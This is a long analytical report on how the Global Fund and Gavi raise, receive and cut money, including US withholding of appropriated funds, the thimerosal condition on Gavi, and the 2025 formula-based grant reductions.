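Both funds ran large COVID-19 appeals, and neither had much trouble collecting the money. The Global Fund had received 98% of its pandemic pledges by September 2022. Gavi ended up with a surplus because demand for the vaccines fell, which is why it has so much old money to repurpose. Governments evidently pay quickly in an emergency that affects their own voters, so the pandemic years are a poor guide to ordinary ones.

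In May 2026, Gavi had contracts for US$4.4 billion, or 44%, of the US$10 billion it then expected for 2026–2030. The Global Fund had signed agreements for 22% of its pledges at the end of March. Gavi's percentage includes old money as well as new pledges, so the difference is not evidence that its donors sign faster. Gavi's finance committee warned that cash could fall significantly in the second half of 2026 if donors did not confirm and pay their pledges. In March, Gavi had about US$1.2 billion in free cash, enough for roughly seven months of average planned spending.

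### From one round to the next

The next table compares targets and pledges. The last column converts pledges to 2025 dollars using the US consumer price index. Gavi's rows cover new money only, and the totals for its first three conferences are the ones Gavi announced at the time.

| Round | Years covered | Target (US$ billion) | Pledged (US$ billion) | Share of target | Pledged, in 2025 dollars |
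|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund, Fourth (2013) | 2014–2016 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 80% | 16.6 |
| Global Fund, Fifth (2016) | 2017–2019 | 13.0 | 12.9 | 99% | 17.3 |
| Global Fund, Sixth (2019) | 2020–2022 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 100% | 17.7 |
| Global Fund, Seventh (2022) | 2023–2025 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 87% | 17.2 |
| Global Fund, Eighth (2025) | 2026–2028 | 18.0 | 12.6 | 70% | 12.6 |
| Gavi, London (2011) | 2011–2015 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 116% | 6.2 |
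| Gavi, Berlin (2015) | 2016–2020 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 100% | 10.2 |
| Gavi, London (2020) | 2021–2025 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 119% | 11.0 |
| Gavi, Brussels (2025) | 2026–2030 | 9.0 | 5.9 (firm by July 2026) | 66% | 5.9 |

The Global Fund's earliest rounds don't fit this comparison well. The First round covered only two years. In the Third round, after the financial crisis, the Fund's highest request was US$20 billion, and by Welch and Laub's count donors met only half of it. Measured against that request, the Third round fell further short than the Eighth, although Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*, calls the Eighth's gap of US$5.36 billion "unprecedented".

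In nominal dollars, the Global Fund's pledges rose by about 7%, 9% and 12% in three successive rounds, then fell by 19%. After adjusting for inflation, there was almost no growth. Pledges stayed between US$16.6 billion and US$17.7 billion for four rounds, which is very steady for voluntary funding, and 2022's record nominal total was worth slightly less than the previous round's. Pledges then fell by about 27% in the next round.

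Those rows exclude the pandemic appeal. With it, the Sixth Replenishment raised US$18.6 billion, so the money available to the Fund had already fallen by 16% when the Seventh began. Leftover pandemic money softened that drop and, according to Welch and Laub, let the Fund invest about US$18 billion during 2023–2025.

How Gavi's latest round compares with 2020 depends even more on what is counted. Gavi did slightly better by the headline total of more than US$9 billion, but raised about a third less if only new donor money that was firm by July 2026 is included. The second comparison somewhat understates the latest round, because a further US$323 million was awaiting confirmation and pledges to Gavi's bond facility, IFFIm, can bring in money after 2030. But it is closer to what taxpayers were asked to provide in the 2025 round.

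These comparisons are imperfect because each fund sets its own target, and a higher target can produce a larger shortfall even if the fund raises the same amount. The Global Fund's Fifth round did well against its target partly because the target was US$2 billion lower than the one before. US consumer prices are also a crude guide to the prices of mosquito nets and vaccines, some of which have become much cheaper.

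Exchange rates distort comparisons of individual pledges between cycles. The British government told parliament, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that its £850 million pledge was "only 5% less" in dollars than its previous one. In pounds the cut was 15%, but the pound was worth more dollars in 2025 than in 2022. The dollar figure matters more to a fund that buys drugs in dollars, while the figure in pounds better measures what the government decided.

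Pledges also cover different numbers of years. According to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*, the European Union's expected pledge is almost the same in total as its previous one, but would be about 26.5% smaller per year if spread over four years instead of three. Sweden's pledge of 683 million kronor covers only 2026, so the Eighth Replenishment's total will rise if Sweden gives again for 2027 and 2028.

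The Global Fund itself puts the fall between its last two rounds at 14%, measured against internally adjusted figures for the Seventh, and says this compares favourably with the 23.1% drop in total aid during 2025. However, the aid figure is corrected for inflation and the 14% is not. After correcting for inflation, announced pledges to the Fund fell by more than total aid did, although over three years rather than one. A fairer comparison is with the development budgets of the Fund's six largest government donors, which Welch and Laub expected to shrink by an average of 38% between 2023 and 2026. The Fund's pledges fell by a smaller percentage than that.

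The fall looks smaller again in terms of cash. Adjusted pledges for the Eighth are US$12.055 billion, slightly more than the US$11.9 billion the Fund has actually received from the Seventh. If donors pay everything, the Fund will have about as many dollars as before, though each will buy less. How much they pay therefore matters a great deal:

| If the Eighth's conversion rate reaches | Cash received (US$ billion) | Shortfall against adjusted pledges (US$ billion) |
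|---|---|---|
| 99%, as the Sixth eventually did | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| 95%, as the Fifth did three months after its cycle | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| 92%, as the Sixth did at that stage | 11.1 | 1.0 |
| 86%, as the Seventh did at that stage | 10.4 | 1.7 |

The Global Fund's adjustments to pledges for 2027–2029 allow well under 1% for non-payment, so its spending plans assume a payment rate close to the one in the table's top row. If donors paid only the share they paid in the Seventh Replenishment, the Fund would fall short by about 14% of the adjusted total, nearly three times the 5% shortfall at which staff may ask the board for further measures.

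### A handful of donors

Dozens of governments, companies and foundations pledge to the Global Fund, but Welch and Laub found that the seven largest donors supplied an average of 82% of the money over three rounds. The United States alone provides 33% of the Fund's funding, according to Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*.

In the Eighth Replenishment the United States pledged US$4.6 billion, or 36% of the total. Germany pledged about US$1.15 billion, the United Kingdom about US$1.1 billion and the Gates Foundation US$912 million. Together these four donors pledged 62% of the total.

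The Global Fund counted 47 donors in its February 2026 paper, but in the Eighth Replenishment it is about as exposed to a donor changing its mind as if it had six donors of equal size. The figure of about six comes from a common measure of concentration, which squares each donor's share, adds up the squares and divides one by the result. This gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration.

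In the last round, the American pledge fell from US$6 billion to US$4.6 billion, which accounts for 46% of the total drop from the previous round. Japan pledged US$1.08 billion in 2022 and 81 billion yen in 2025, which was worth roughly half as much, partly because the yen had weakened. Together, the two donors account for nearly two thirds of the drop. Spain, Ireland and India raised their pledges, and South Africa's government more than doubled its own to US$26.6 million, but the American cut was more than fifty times that amount.

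The one-third limit on the American share can make the concentration worse. When American funding is at the limit, each dollar that other donors withdraw also removes up to 50 cents of American money. Larger pledges from other donors can likewise allow more American money, and campaigners have long used this to persuade other governments to give more.

Private donors have become more important. By January 2026 they had pledged a record US$1.34 billion, 11% of the total at that date. They also made 84% of the US$185 million in additional pledges the Fund collected for the Seventh Replenishment after November 2022. This money does not depend on elections, but two thirds of the US$1.34 billion comes from one foundation.

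### What unsteady aid costs

In 2003 Aleš Bulíř and Javier Hamann of the International Monetary Fund compared aid with tax revenue in dozens of aid-receiving countries from the 1970s to the 1990s. After removing the long-run trend from each series, they found that aid fluctuated more than tax revenue, and that the difference was greater in countries that relied on aid the most. Aid also tended to fall when tax revenue fell, making bad years worse.

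They then found that donors' commitments helped very little or not at all in predicting what donors would pay. They saw no improvement when they returned to the question in 2008, after donors had promised to do better.

In 2008, Homi Kharas of the Brookings Institution estimated that volatility reduced the value of aid by 15% to 20%, or about US$16 billion a year at the time. In his model, a country would be as well off with US$80 to US$85 of perfectly steady aid as with US$100 of the usual kind. He treated aid as a financial asset. Investors pay less for an asset with unsteady returns than for a risk-free one with the same average return, and less still if its returns are poor when their other income is poor.

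Christopher Lane and Amanda Glassman made a similar complaint about health aid in the same years, finding much of it short-term and hard to predict. Health programmes cope badly with unpredictable funding because patients on antiretroviral drugs need them every day for life, and a ministry that cannot foresee its income will hesitate to put new patients on treatment.

Other economists have questioned whether volatility is always harmful. Lisa Chauvet and Patrick Guillaumont argued in 2009 that aid should be judged by whether it steadies a country's total income. Many poor countries depend on exports whose prices fluctuate sharply, and even unsteady aid can offset some of that fluctuation. Some volatility in aid is also desirable, since a country struck by drought or war should receive more than it did the year before. Measures that treat every departure from the trend as harmful wrongly include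 these increases.

Another reason Kharas's 15% to 20% cannot simply be subtracted from the value of a Global Fund pledge is that he measured aid as it reached countries. The Fund has a large cash balance, so it can keep paying countries for some months when a donor is late. Bulíř and Hamann's findings on commitments do not carry over neatly either, because they were trying to predict payments to single countries in single years, which is much harder than predicting the Fund's total receipts. Donors' total pledges predict those receipts to within about 15% even in the worst recent cycle, measured on adjusted pledges.

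### Do multi-year rounds make the flow steadier?

The Global Fund's yearly cash receipts suggest that pledges help keep its cash income steady within a cycle. Donors paid it US$4.61 billion in 2023, US$4.86 billion in 2024 and US$4.09 billion in 2025, including late payments on earlier pledges. The standard deviation of those three figures is about 7% of their average. The contributions in the Fund's accounts, which can be recorded in a different year from the payment, varied far more, at US$6.35 billion, US$3.30 billion and US$3.70 billion.

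Individual donors' payments are less steady than the total. Welch and Laub found that the payments donors report to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the official aid statistics, can vary greatly from year to year. Australia's payments are irregular because it shifts money between global health commitments as needs change, while Denmark usually pays in more even amounts. Some of these irregularities cancel out in a pooled fund, but pooling cannot help when many donors cut at once, as they did in 2025, or when the largest donor cuts.

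Interest has also filled part of the gap. The Fund earned US$762 million on its investments between the start of 2023 and September 2025, while adjusted pledges for the cycle grew by only US$203 million. That income equalled almost half of the US$1.7 billion in uncertain pledges. Interest rates were high in that period, and the Fund warns that future returns may differ greatly or even be negative.

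None of this proves that the rounds cause the steadiness. A proper test would compare payments by the same donors, in the same years, to similar organisations with and without multi-year pledges. A rougher comparison is with the Fund's own early years, when Greene found that donors paid their one-year pledges almost in full and with little delay. Donors now pledge three years ahead and pay a smaller share on time, as one would expect when more budgets, and perhaps an election, fall between the pledge and the payment. The longer pledges also let the Fund plan much further ahead than it could in 2005.

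## Why do donors pay late, pay less or attach conditions?

A government that pledges money for three or five years usually cannot yet spend it, because its legislature approves spending one year at a time. Each instalment needs a new budget, and an election, a deficit or a new minister can delay or reduce the payment. Even after the legislature approves an instalment, the executive may withhold it.

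In 2025 and 2026, the United States withheld money that Congress had already approved for Gavi and the Global Fund. It is the Global Fund's largest donor and used to be one of Gavi's largest. Other donors mostly gave less because their aid budgets were shrinking, or gave late because their budget calendars did not match the funds'.

### How American money reaches Geneva

The president's administration makes American pledges, but only Congress can provide the money. The administration sends Congress a budget request each year, and Congress may approve more, less or nothing. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, reports that the request for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) limited US money for the Eighth Replenishment to 20% of all contributions, or US$2.4 billion over three years. The administration went on to pledge US$4.6 billion in November 2025.

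Congress approved US$1.25 billion for the first instalment of the pledge, according to the *FY27 Appropriations Cheat Sheet*, a briefing by the American anti-poverty campaign group RESULTS. The Senate had proposed that amount, and the House of Representatives had proposed US$1.5 billion. Three equal instalments would have been US$1.53 billion each. To cover the whole pledge, Congress must now provide an average of US$1.675 billion a year for the next two years, unless leftover money from earlier years makes up the difference.

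After Congress approves the money, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, releases it to the State Department. The department must then obligate it, or make a legally binding commitment to pay a particular recipient, before the cash can go out. Money that Congress has approved but no department has committed is called an unobligated balance, and an administration can build one up by not acting.

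Appropriations also expire. KFF notes that the 2026 act keeps the Global Fund's money available for five years but Gavi's for only one, down from two. An administration that opposes Gavi can therefore let the money lapse by waiting a few months. The Global Fund's longer window makes it less likely to lose its money, but also puts less pressure on the administration to pay by any particular date.

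Congress has tried to prevent underpayment and delay. The 2026 act forbids the administration to provide less than the listed amounts for global health, and the accompanying statement includes a request for quarterly payments to the Global Fund "to the fullest extent practicable", which leaves plenty of room for delay. Congress has also withdrawn funding itself. In 2025 it cancelled US$500 million of global health money that it had approved earlier.

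### One dollar for every two

American law has long set the one-third limit on the US share at exactly 33% of everything the Global Fund receives. The limit is meant to cap American spending and to push other donors to give more. If the United States gives U and all other donors together give O, then

U ≤ 0.33 × (U + O), which means U ≤ 0.49 × O

In practice, the United States can give about one dollar for every two from other donors. This table applies that ratio to each of the last two rounds separately.

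| US$ billion | Seventh Replenishment | Eighth Replenishment |
|---|---|---|
| Total pledges | 15.67 | 12.64 |
| American pledge | 6.00 | 4.60 |
| Pledges from everyone else | 9.67 | 8.04 |
| Most the United States could pay | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| American money without a match | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Pledges needed from others to release the full American pledge | 12.0 | 9.2 |

Just after the Johannesburg summit, Think Global Health, a website of the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that other donors had to add US$2.46 billion before the United States could pay its full US$4.6 billion. They have since added about US$1.3 billion, so roughly US$1.2 billion is still needed.

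The Global Fund deducted unmatched American money from the Seventh Replenishment's total, but it does not seem to have done so for the Eighth, where set-asides account for most of the US$588 million in deductions. If the United States applied the matching ratio strictly to the Eighth, the Fund could lose up to US$580 million that it is counting on. That is 4.8% of adjusted pledges, just under the 5% threshold for going to the board.

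The Fund may still be right to count the money. KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025, updated August 2026) explains that the legal limit lapsed on 25 March 2025, along with other temporary parts of the law behind PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme. The limit now applies only if Congress writes it into another act. But the administration presented its 2025 pledge as a match of one dollar for every two, up to US$4.6 billion, so it may keep to the ratio even if the law doesn't require it.

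The limit's effect also depends on the period it covers. RESULTS has drafted wording for Congress that would count all contributions since fiscal year 2004, so the United States could pay more than a third of one round if it had paid less than a third of an earlier one. It has paid well under a third of the Seventh Replenishment so far, which leaves room to pay more than a third of the Eighth, but paying the rest of its Seventh Replenishment pledge would use up that room.

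The match has already reduced what Congress approves. In fiscal year 2024 Congress gave the Global Fund less than the year before, and explained the reduction as "a result of other donor contributions". When other donors give less in a round, Congress can therefore approve less a year or more later.

### Half of a US$6 billion pledge

By July 2025 the United States had paid US$1.8 billion of the Biden administration's US$6 billion pledge to the Seventh Replenishment, according to Devex's *$1.4B Global Fund cuts hit over 100 countries*. The Fund was then calling full payment of the round "highly uncertain". By late November, Think Global Health put US payments at US$3.12 billion, which is 52% of the pledge, or about 65% of the US$4.8 billion that the match could release.

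Congress had approved much of the rest. It appropriated US$1.65 billion for the Global Fund in each of fiscal years 2024 and 2025, but the administration had left almost US$2 billion of that US$3.3 billion unobligated, by RESULTS's count. The advocacy group Friends of the Global Fight welcomed the United States' new US$4.6 billion pledge the day it was announced in Johannesburg, but its *Friends statement on the U.S. commitment to the Global Fund* called the pledge strong only "as long as the U.S. also meets its commitment to the 7th replenishment".

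The match explains why the United States could not pay the full US$6 billion, but not why payments stopped near US$3.1 billion. If US$3.12 billion of the US$11.9 billion the Fund had received by March 2026 came from the United States, other donors had paid about US$8.8 billion, enough to match US$4.4 billion. The United States could then have paid nearly US$1.3 billion more, even if only other donors' cash counted, not their pledges. This supports the complaint in RESULTS's *U.S. recommits to 1:2 match for Global Fund* that other donors had already matched the money still in the US Treasury, though they may not have matched all of it.

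The gap between US$4.8 billion and US$3.12 billion is about US$1.7 billion, the same amount that the Global Fund classed as uncertain in September 2025. One government's decisions therefore probably account for most of that uncertainty.

In a statement accompanying the 2026 act, which the president signed on 3 February, Congress said there were "sufficient unobligated balances" from earlier years to fulfil the pledge to the Seventh Replenishment and fund the first instalment of the Eighth. The administration therefore needed no further vote before paying. Chris Collins later told a House subcommittee that more than US$3 billion of appropriations for the Global Fund remained unspent, including the US$1.25 billion for 2026 (*House Testimony by President & CEO Chris Collins*). On 6 August 2026 KFF reported that the administration had still not handed over everything Congress had approved for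 the Seventh.

The administration has also held back other aid money. In August 2026 a group of mostly Democratic lawmakers wrote to the State Department and OMB to complain that US$7.5 billion in international funding, including more than US$3 billion for global health, was unobligated and due to expire on 30 September (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). OMB was keeping about US$1.35 billion of the health money to pay for closing down USAID, the former American aid agency. The letter covers the whole global health account, not the Global Fund in particular.

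### Gavi, thimerosal and US$600 million

In the Global Fund's case the administration mostly delayed payment. With Gavi it refused openly, and then set conditions.

In June 2024 the first lady, Jill Biden, announced an American pledge to Gavi of at least US$1.58 billion over five years. The official notice, *First Lady Dr. Jill Biden announces $1.58 billion to support Gavi* (2024), describes it as the country's first five-year commitment to Gavi. She said the president was making the pledge "working with Congress", since he could not provide the money himself. The pledge came to about US$316 million a year, slightly more than the US$300 million Congress had approved for 2024.

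Seven months later a new president took office. On 25 June 2025 the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Gavi's summit in Brussels that the United States would give nothing more until Gavi had "re-earned the public trust". According to Fortune (2025), he objected to Gavi's advice that pregnant women get COVID-19 vaccines and to its funding of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. He cited research in which girls who had received that vaccine were more likely to die of other causes.

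Gavi (2025) replied the same day that it follows an independent expert group convened by WHO, which had reviewed all the data, including the studies that raised concerns, and still recommended the vaccine. An alternative version causes fewer reactions such as fever, but its protection wears off sooner. Rich countries can make up for this with extra booster doses. The experts preferred the longer-lasting version for countries where whooping cough is common and clinics are few.

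Congress approved US$300 million for Gavi in each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026, but the administration released neither sum. By January 2026 the United States had lost its seat on Gavi's board. *US loses Gavi board seat after withholding funding* (Ravelo, 2026) quotes Gavi's explanation that donors divide their five seats according to what each has committed for the period, and that the United States "has not yet pledged". Gavi and its donors were therefore no longer counting the US$1.58 billion pledge of 2024.

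The administration's main condition became public on 28 January, when a US official told Reuters that the government would withhold new funding until Gavi had a plan to remove vaccines containing thimerosal and had begun to carry it out. Reuters' *US conditions funding to global vaccine group on dropping mercury-based preservative* (2026) reports that the condition covered both future money and money Congress had already approved.

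Thimerosal is a preservative that contains mercury. Manufacturers add it to some multi-dose vials because bacteria or fungi can get in each time a health worker draws a dose. About 14% of Gavi's vaccines contain it, according to Health Policy Watch's *US Freezes All Funds to Gavi Over Vaccine Preservative Thimerosal*. Anti-vaccine groups, including one that Kennedy founded, have long linked it to autism. Decades of studies have found no such link, and the US Food and Drug Administration itself describes thimerosal as having a long record of safe use.

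The official told Reuters that the aim was to match Gavi's practice to that of the United States, Canada and most of Europe. Those countries have largely stopped using thimerosal, but they mostly buy single-dose vials, which do not need a preservative. Multi-dose vials are cheaper and easier to transport, which matters more to a fund that buys vaccines for the poorest countries.

The US money for Gavi for both 2025 and 2026 was due to expire on 30 September 2026, because the 2025 money was available for two years and the 2026 money for only one. CIDRAP's *US lawmakers seek answers on blocked funding for Gavi* reported that three Republican and three Democratic senators wrote to the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, asking him to release the money. In early June, Rubio said it was time to re-engage with Gavi. On 29 July, the Department of Health and Human Services and the State Department announced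 that they would "immediately release" all US$600 million.

The joint statement lists what the two departments obtained in return. Gavi would "make every effort" to replace mercury-containing vaccines against meningitis, pneumococcal disease and hepatitis B, and to replace a five-in-one childhood vaccine with a six-in-one that also protects against polio. It would set up a dedicated unit to follow research on vaccine safety. It had already stopped buying COVID-19 vaccines for routine use, cut its staff in Geneva and reduced funding for partners such as WHO, which the United States had left. The administration added that no American money could reach WHO through Gavi, that it expected its board seat back, and that future funding would depend on progress.

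Gavi had already planned much of this. It told Sassmannshausen (2026, *Gavi Welcomes Restoration of US Funding*) that it had begun supporting the six-in-one vaccine and a broader meningitis vaccine in 2023, but that a lack of money had slowed the change. It had also promised to cut the cost of its secretariat by 30% before Kennedy spoke in Brussels, according to the Center for Global Development's *Mind the Gap*. The American list goes beyond these two vaccines. Gavi insisted that any change still needed its board's approval and depended on demand from countries, manufacturing capacity and price, and said it would continue to follow the scientific consensus.

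The ban on funding WHO has even less practical effect. Gavi will spend the American money on vaccines and pay WHO from other donors' contributions, which it told Sassmannshausen was consistent with its past practice. A donor that restricts its own money changes little unless so many others adopt the same restriction that the remaining unrestricted money can't cover the banned item.

Gavi now says on its page about the United States that the country "has provided" both sums of US$300 million. The page's breakdown of money received stops at 30 June 2026, a month before the announcement, so readers cannot tell from it when the cash arrived or whether all of it did. The two sums total US$600 million, which is 38% of the pledge that Jill Biden announced. The rest depends on annual votes in Congress and on an administration whose latest budget request contained no money for Gavi.

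### Smaller budgets and mismatched calendars

Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% between 2024 and 2025, which affected both funds. Even governments that had no objection to either fund gave less.

France made one of the deepest cuts. It had been the Global Fund's second-largest donor and had raised its pledge by 20% in each of the previous two rounds, but for the Eighth Replenishment it planned to cut its contribution by 58%, from €1.6 billion to about €670 million. France's foreign ministry told Health Policy Watch that the government had to cut its deficit to 5% of national income in 2026, and that the reduced contribution "in no way" changed its commitment to global health. President Macron's government had lost its parliamentary majority and passed the 2026 budget only by using a constitutional power that avoids an ordinary vote.

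Germany and the United Kingdom also reduced their support. Think Global Health compared the pledges donors made in Johannesburg with the average they had paid per round since 2017.

| Donor | Average paid per round, 2017–2025 (US$ million) | Pledge for 2026–2028 (US$ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1,460 | 1,110 | −24% |
| Canada | 796 | 724 | −9% |
| Germany | 1,200 | 1,150 | −4% |
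| Netherlands | 167 | 169 | +1% |
| Italy | 165 | 173 | +5% |

The comparison is between money that donors have already paid and money they have only promised, so it understates the cut by any donor that doesn't pay its new pledge in full.

The United Kingdom had lowered its pledge to Gavi from £1.6 billion to £1.25 billion five months earlier. Norway lowered its pledge from 10 billion to 8 billion kroner, of which only 5 billion was new, according to the Center for Global Development. The other 3 billion was money Norway still owed to Gavi's bond facility, IFFIm, under an earlier pledge. Australia and the United Kingdom also counted older IFFIm commitments toward their pledges.

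The effect of the aid cuts is hard to separate from that of the two funds' overlapping rounds. Either could explain why the United Kingdom reduced both its pledges, but the Gates Foundation, whose money does not come from an aid budget, pledged Gavi about the same US$1.6 billion as five years earlier.

Some donors were willing to give but could not commit money for a fund's whole funding period. The European Union plans its spending seven years at a time, and its current plan ends in 2027. In 2024 the European Commission could therefore pledge money to Gavi for only 2026 and 2027, the first two years of a five-year period. It pledged €260 million. It gave the same reason for missing the Johannesburg summit. A seven-year budget makes long pledges easier only when the fund's period falls inside it.

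Elections and parliamentary timetables kept other donors from pledging to Gavi in Brussels. Judging by the amounts involved, most have since followed through. Gavi told its board in July 2026 that pledges awaiting final confirmation had fallen from US$887 million to US$323 million in about seven months. Some donors have committed for less than the full five years, so Gavi will have to ask them again before 2030.

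Exchange rates can reduce the dollar value of a payment even when the donor pays what it pledged. Gavi converts direct contributions for 2026–2030 at the exchange rates of 25 June 2025, so its published totals stay the same when currencies move. The number of dollars it can buy with those contributions still changes, unless it has hedged.

### The case for donor discretion

Governments answer to voters, so they have good reason to avoid promises they cannot take back. A government elected on a promise to cut the deficit can fairly object if its predecessor has committed the money for years ahead. France's ministry made a version of this argument when it presented its cut as a matter of public finances.

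Donors also want leverage over how a fund spends their money. The US administration argues that aid must produce measurable results, and HHS said it would judge any future support for Gavi by performance. According to Devex's *US doles out pleasant surprise for the global community*, a State Department official called the smaller pledge to the Global Fund a "modest decline" to account for "needed reforms and efficiencies". The Global Fund can hardly object in principle to donors reviewing its results, since it reviews the results of the programmes it funds every year before it releases more money.

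This kind of leverage has worked before. Germany and Sweden held back payments to the Global Fund in January 2011, after the press reported misuse of grant money that the Fund's own inspector general had uncovered. The Fund appointed an independent panel to examine its financial controls and then overhauled them. A donor bound to pay regardless would have had less influence, though it could still have raised the matter on the board.

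The American cases of 2025 and 2026 are harder to defend by appeal to democratic control, because Congress is also elected and had voted to pay both funds. An administration that withholds approved money overrules the legislature as well as its predecessor. The lawmakers who wrote in August 2026 argued that the administration had a legal duty to spend the money as Congress had directed.

The thimerosal condition also shows that donors with discretion can withhold money for bad reasons as well as good ones. In 2011 donors were responding to misuse that the Global Fund's investigators had documented. In 2026 the US administration asked Gavi to act against a risk for which decades of research had found no evidence, and it withheld money for other vaccines in the meantime. Gavi's board, where the United States held a seat until the end of 2025, exists to settle such disputes with recipient countries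 present, but a large donor can bypass it by bargaining separately with Gavi's staff.

The timing of conditions also matters. Other donors knew about the one-third limit before they pledged, but the thimerosal condition became public only after Congress had approved the first US$300 million and Gavi's five-year period had begun.

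## What do the funds do when the money falls short?

A fund can cover a small or temporary shortfall from its reserve or with a short-term loan, but a large one leads to smaller grants. The Global Fund cancelled a round of applications in 2011, and in 2025 it took back US$1.43 billion from grants it had already awarded. Gavi cut its plan for 2026–2030 a few months before the period began.

### The cancelled round of 2011

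Until 2011, countries applied to the Global Fund in numbered rounds. The board opened a round when it expected to have money, independent experts reviewed the applications, and the board approved those that passed. The Fund invited applications for Round 11 in August 2011. At a meeting in Accra that November, the board cancelled the round before the deadline for applications and announced that the Fund would have no money for new grants until 2014.

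The shortfall had built up over a year. In October 2010 the Fund's pledges and expected contributions for 2011–2013 came to about US$11.7 billion, US$1.3 billion less than the cheapest of the three plans it had shown donors. Some donors then paid late or gave less, during the euro area debt crisis and after the reports of misused grants.

The Fund's own rules concentrated the shortfall on new grants. Renewals of existing grants had first claim on its income, and it still signed new grants only when it already had the full sum. If renewals take 90% of a fund's income, a 10% fall in income leaves nothing for new grants.

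The board replaced Round 11 with a Transitional Funding Mechanism. A programme whose grant would run out before April 2014 could apply for up to two years of funding to keep essential services going, but not to expand them. The board also stopped renewing most grants to the richer middle-income members of the G20, such as China.

In May 2012, six months after the cancellation, the Fund announced that it expected to have US$1.6 billion more to invest by 2014 than it had thought. Some donors had paid early or resumed payments, and the board's decisions had freed existing money. The cancellation probably alarmed donors into paying, so the recovery doesn't prove that the round could have gone ahead. By then, countries had abandoned applications they had spent months preparing.

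Much of the evidence about the consequences comes from organisations that were campaigning for more money. *Losing Ground* (2012), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), includes case studies of countries that had postponed plans to treat people with HIV earlier and with better drugs. In Myanmar, according to MSF, Round 11 was to have paid for HIV treatment for 46,500 more people and for the treatment of 10,000 people with drug-resistant tuberculosis. Those are planned figures, and the expert panel might have rejected Myanmar's application.

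The number of people on antiretroviral therapy in programmes supported by the Fund still rose from 3.3 million at the end of 2011 to 4.2 million a year later, because grants from earlier rounds continued to pay out. The cancellation slowed later growth, but nobody can observe how many people would have started treatment if the round had gone ahead.

The Fund then abolished rounds. Since 2014 it has told each country in advance how much it may apply for. Under the old system, a shortfall affected only the countries waiting to apply, but with these allocations the Fund could spread a cut across all countries.

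### US$1.43 billion from grants already awarded

In April 2025, with billions of dollars in pledges still unpaid, the Global Fund told countries to postpone lower-priority work. At its May meeting, the board discussed cutting grants across the whole portfolio. The Fund had never done this before, and it would mean revising more than 200 grants. *Approach to mid-cycle grant adaptations* (Global Fund, 2025), prepared for that meeting, compares four ways to divide the cut.

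| Option | Staff's assessment |
|---|---|
| Cut every country's allocation by the same percentage | Ignores how much each country has already spent |
| Rerun the original allocation formula with a smaller total | Would cut many countries very steeply |
| Divide the money again according to revised health priorities | Existing budgets had become a poor guide to what was essential, because other donors were withdrawing |
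| Cut every grant's unspent money by the same percentage | Recommended, because it allows for the timing of the cut and lets countries replan everything they have left |

The recommended option uses this formula for each grant:

new budget = t − r × u ÷ (sum of all u)

Here t is the grant's current budget, r is the total the Fund needs to remove, and u is the money the grant will not have spent by 30 June 2025. A country's new allocation is the sum of its grants' new budgets.

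Because r divided by the sum of all u is the same for every grant, the formula applies the same percentage to each grant's unspent money. The Fund set r at US$1.60 billion, 16% of what it expected to be unspent. That implies that it expected about US$10 billion, or three quarters of all grant budgets, to be unspent, although the three-year cycle was nearly half over.

For a grant of US$100 million, the 16% rate works out as follows.

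| Share of the grant unspent | Calculation | Money removed (US$ million) | New budget (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.16 × 25 | 4.0 | 96.0 |
| 80% | 0.16 × 80 | 12.8 | 87.2 |
| 100% (not yet started) | 0.16 × 100 | 16.0 | 84.0 |

Staff showed the board three unnamed countries much like these. One, a low-income country with a heavy malaria burden, had spent over 75% of its budget, so it had little time or money left to adapt. Another, an upper-middle-income country, had not started its grants and received no help from the main American AIDS and malaria programmes, so it could plan around the cut from the beginning.

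The country in the middle shows the formula's weakness. It was poor and had high rates of all three diseases, but it had spent only about 20% of its budget, so it would lose nearly 13%. It also relied heavily on American aid, which was shrinking at the same time. Unspent money is a good measure of how easily a grant can shrink, but not of need, because a programme may spend slowly due to a war or a weak health ministry. If countries expect the Fund to use the formula again, they also have a reason to spend quickly.

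The staff had to estimate u because spending figures for June would not arrive until later in the year. If they expected a grant to be 70% unspent and it was really 60% unspent, it lost 11.2% of its budget instead of 9.6%.

Staff then adjusted the results for individual countries, considering conflict, the cost of essential services and, where they had the information, cuts by other donors. These adjustments returned US$166 million, about a tenth of what the formula had removed. The final cut of US$1.43 billion reduced grant budgets from US$13.33 billion to US$11.90 billion, or by 11% on average.

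The Fund exempted money from private donors, debt swaps and blended finance, which combines grants with loans. So a donor that had tied its money to a purpose could be more confident that the purpose would still be funded than a donor that had given without restrictions.

### What countries had to decide

The Fund gave each country a fixed total and suggested amounts for each grant, and let the country choose what to drop. It had considered ordering programmes to stop certain work, which would have been faster but would have given countries little say. The national committees that oversee grants, which include officials, charities and people living with the diseases, received the new totals and had to endorse the revised plans. They had two weeks to respond to each plan, and the Fund could settle the amounts itself if a committee missed the deadline.

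The Fund suggested that countries prioritize keeping everyone with HIV on treatment, continuing to diagnose and treat tuberculosis, and making sure that clinics could test for and treat malaria. It suggested that they keep supplying HIV prevention drugs to current users but limit new users to groups with high infection rates. It ranked preventive malaria medicine for children in the rainy season below mosquito control, and suggested replacing some large health surveys with smaller, cheaper checks.

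### The Inspector General's review

The Fund's Inspector General, an internal watchdog that reports to the board, examined the process while it was under way. The Global Fund's *Rapid Assurance Review* (2025) gives the process the best available rating, "no material issues noted". Staff had completed the process in six and a half weeks, applied the formula consistently and made reasonable assumptions about which donors would pay. Later payments had broadly confirmed those assumptions.

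However, the Inspector General did not judge whether the formula was a good one, because staff had already discussed it with the board. The review also left out the cuts to catalytic investments and how the Fund told countries their new totals. It offers less assurance than a normal audit. The reviewers also gave staff feedback as the process developed, which the Inspector General acknowledges as a risk to their independence.

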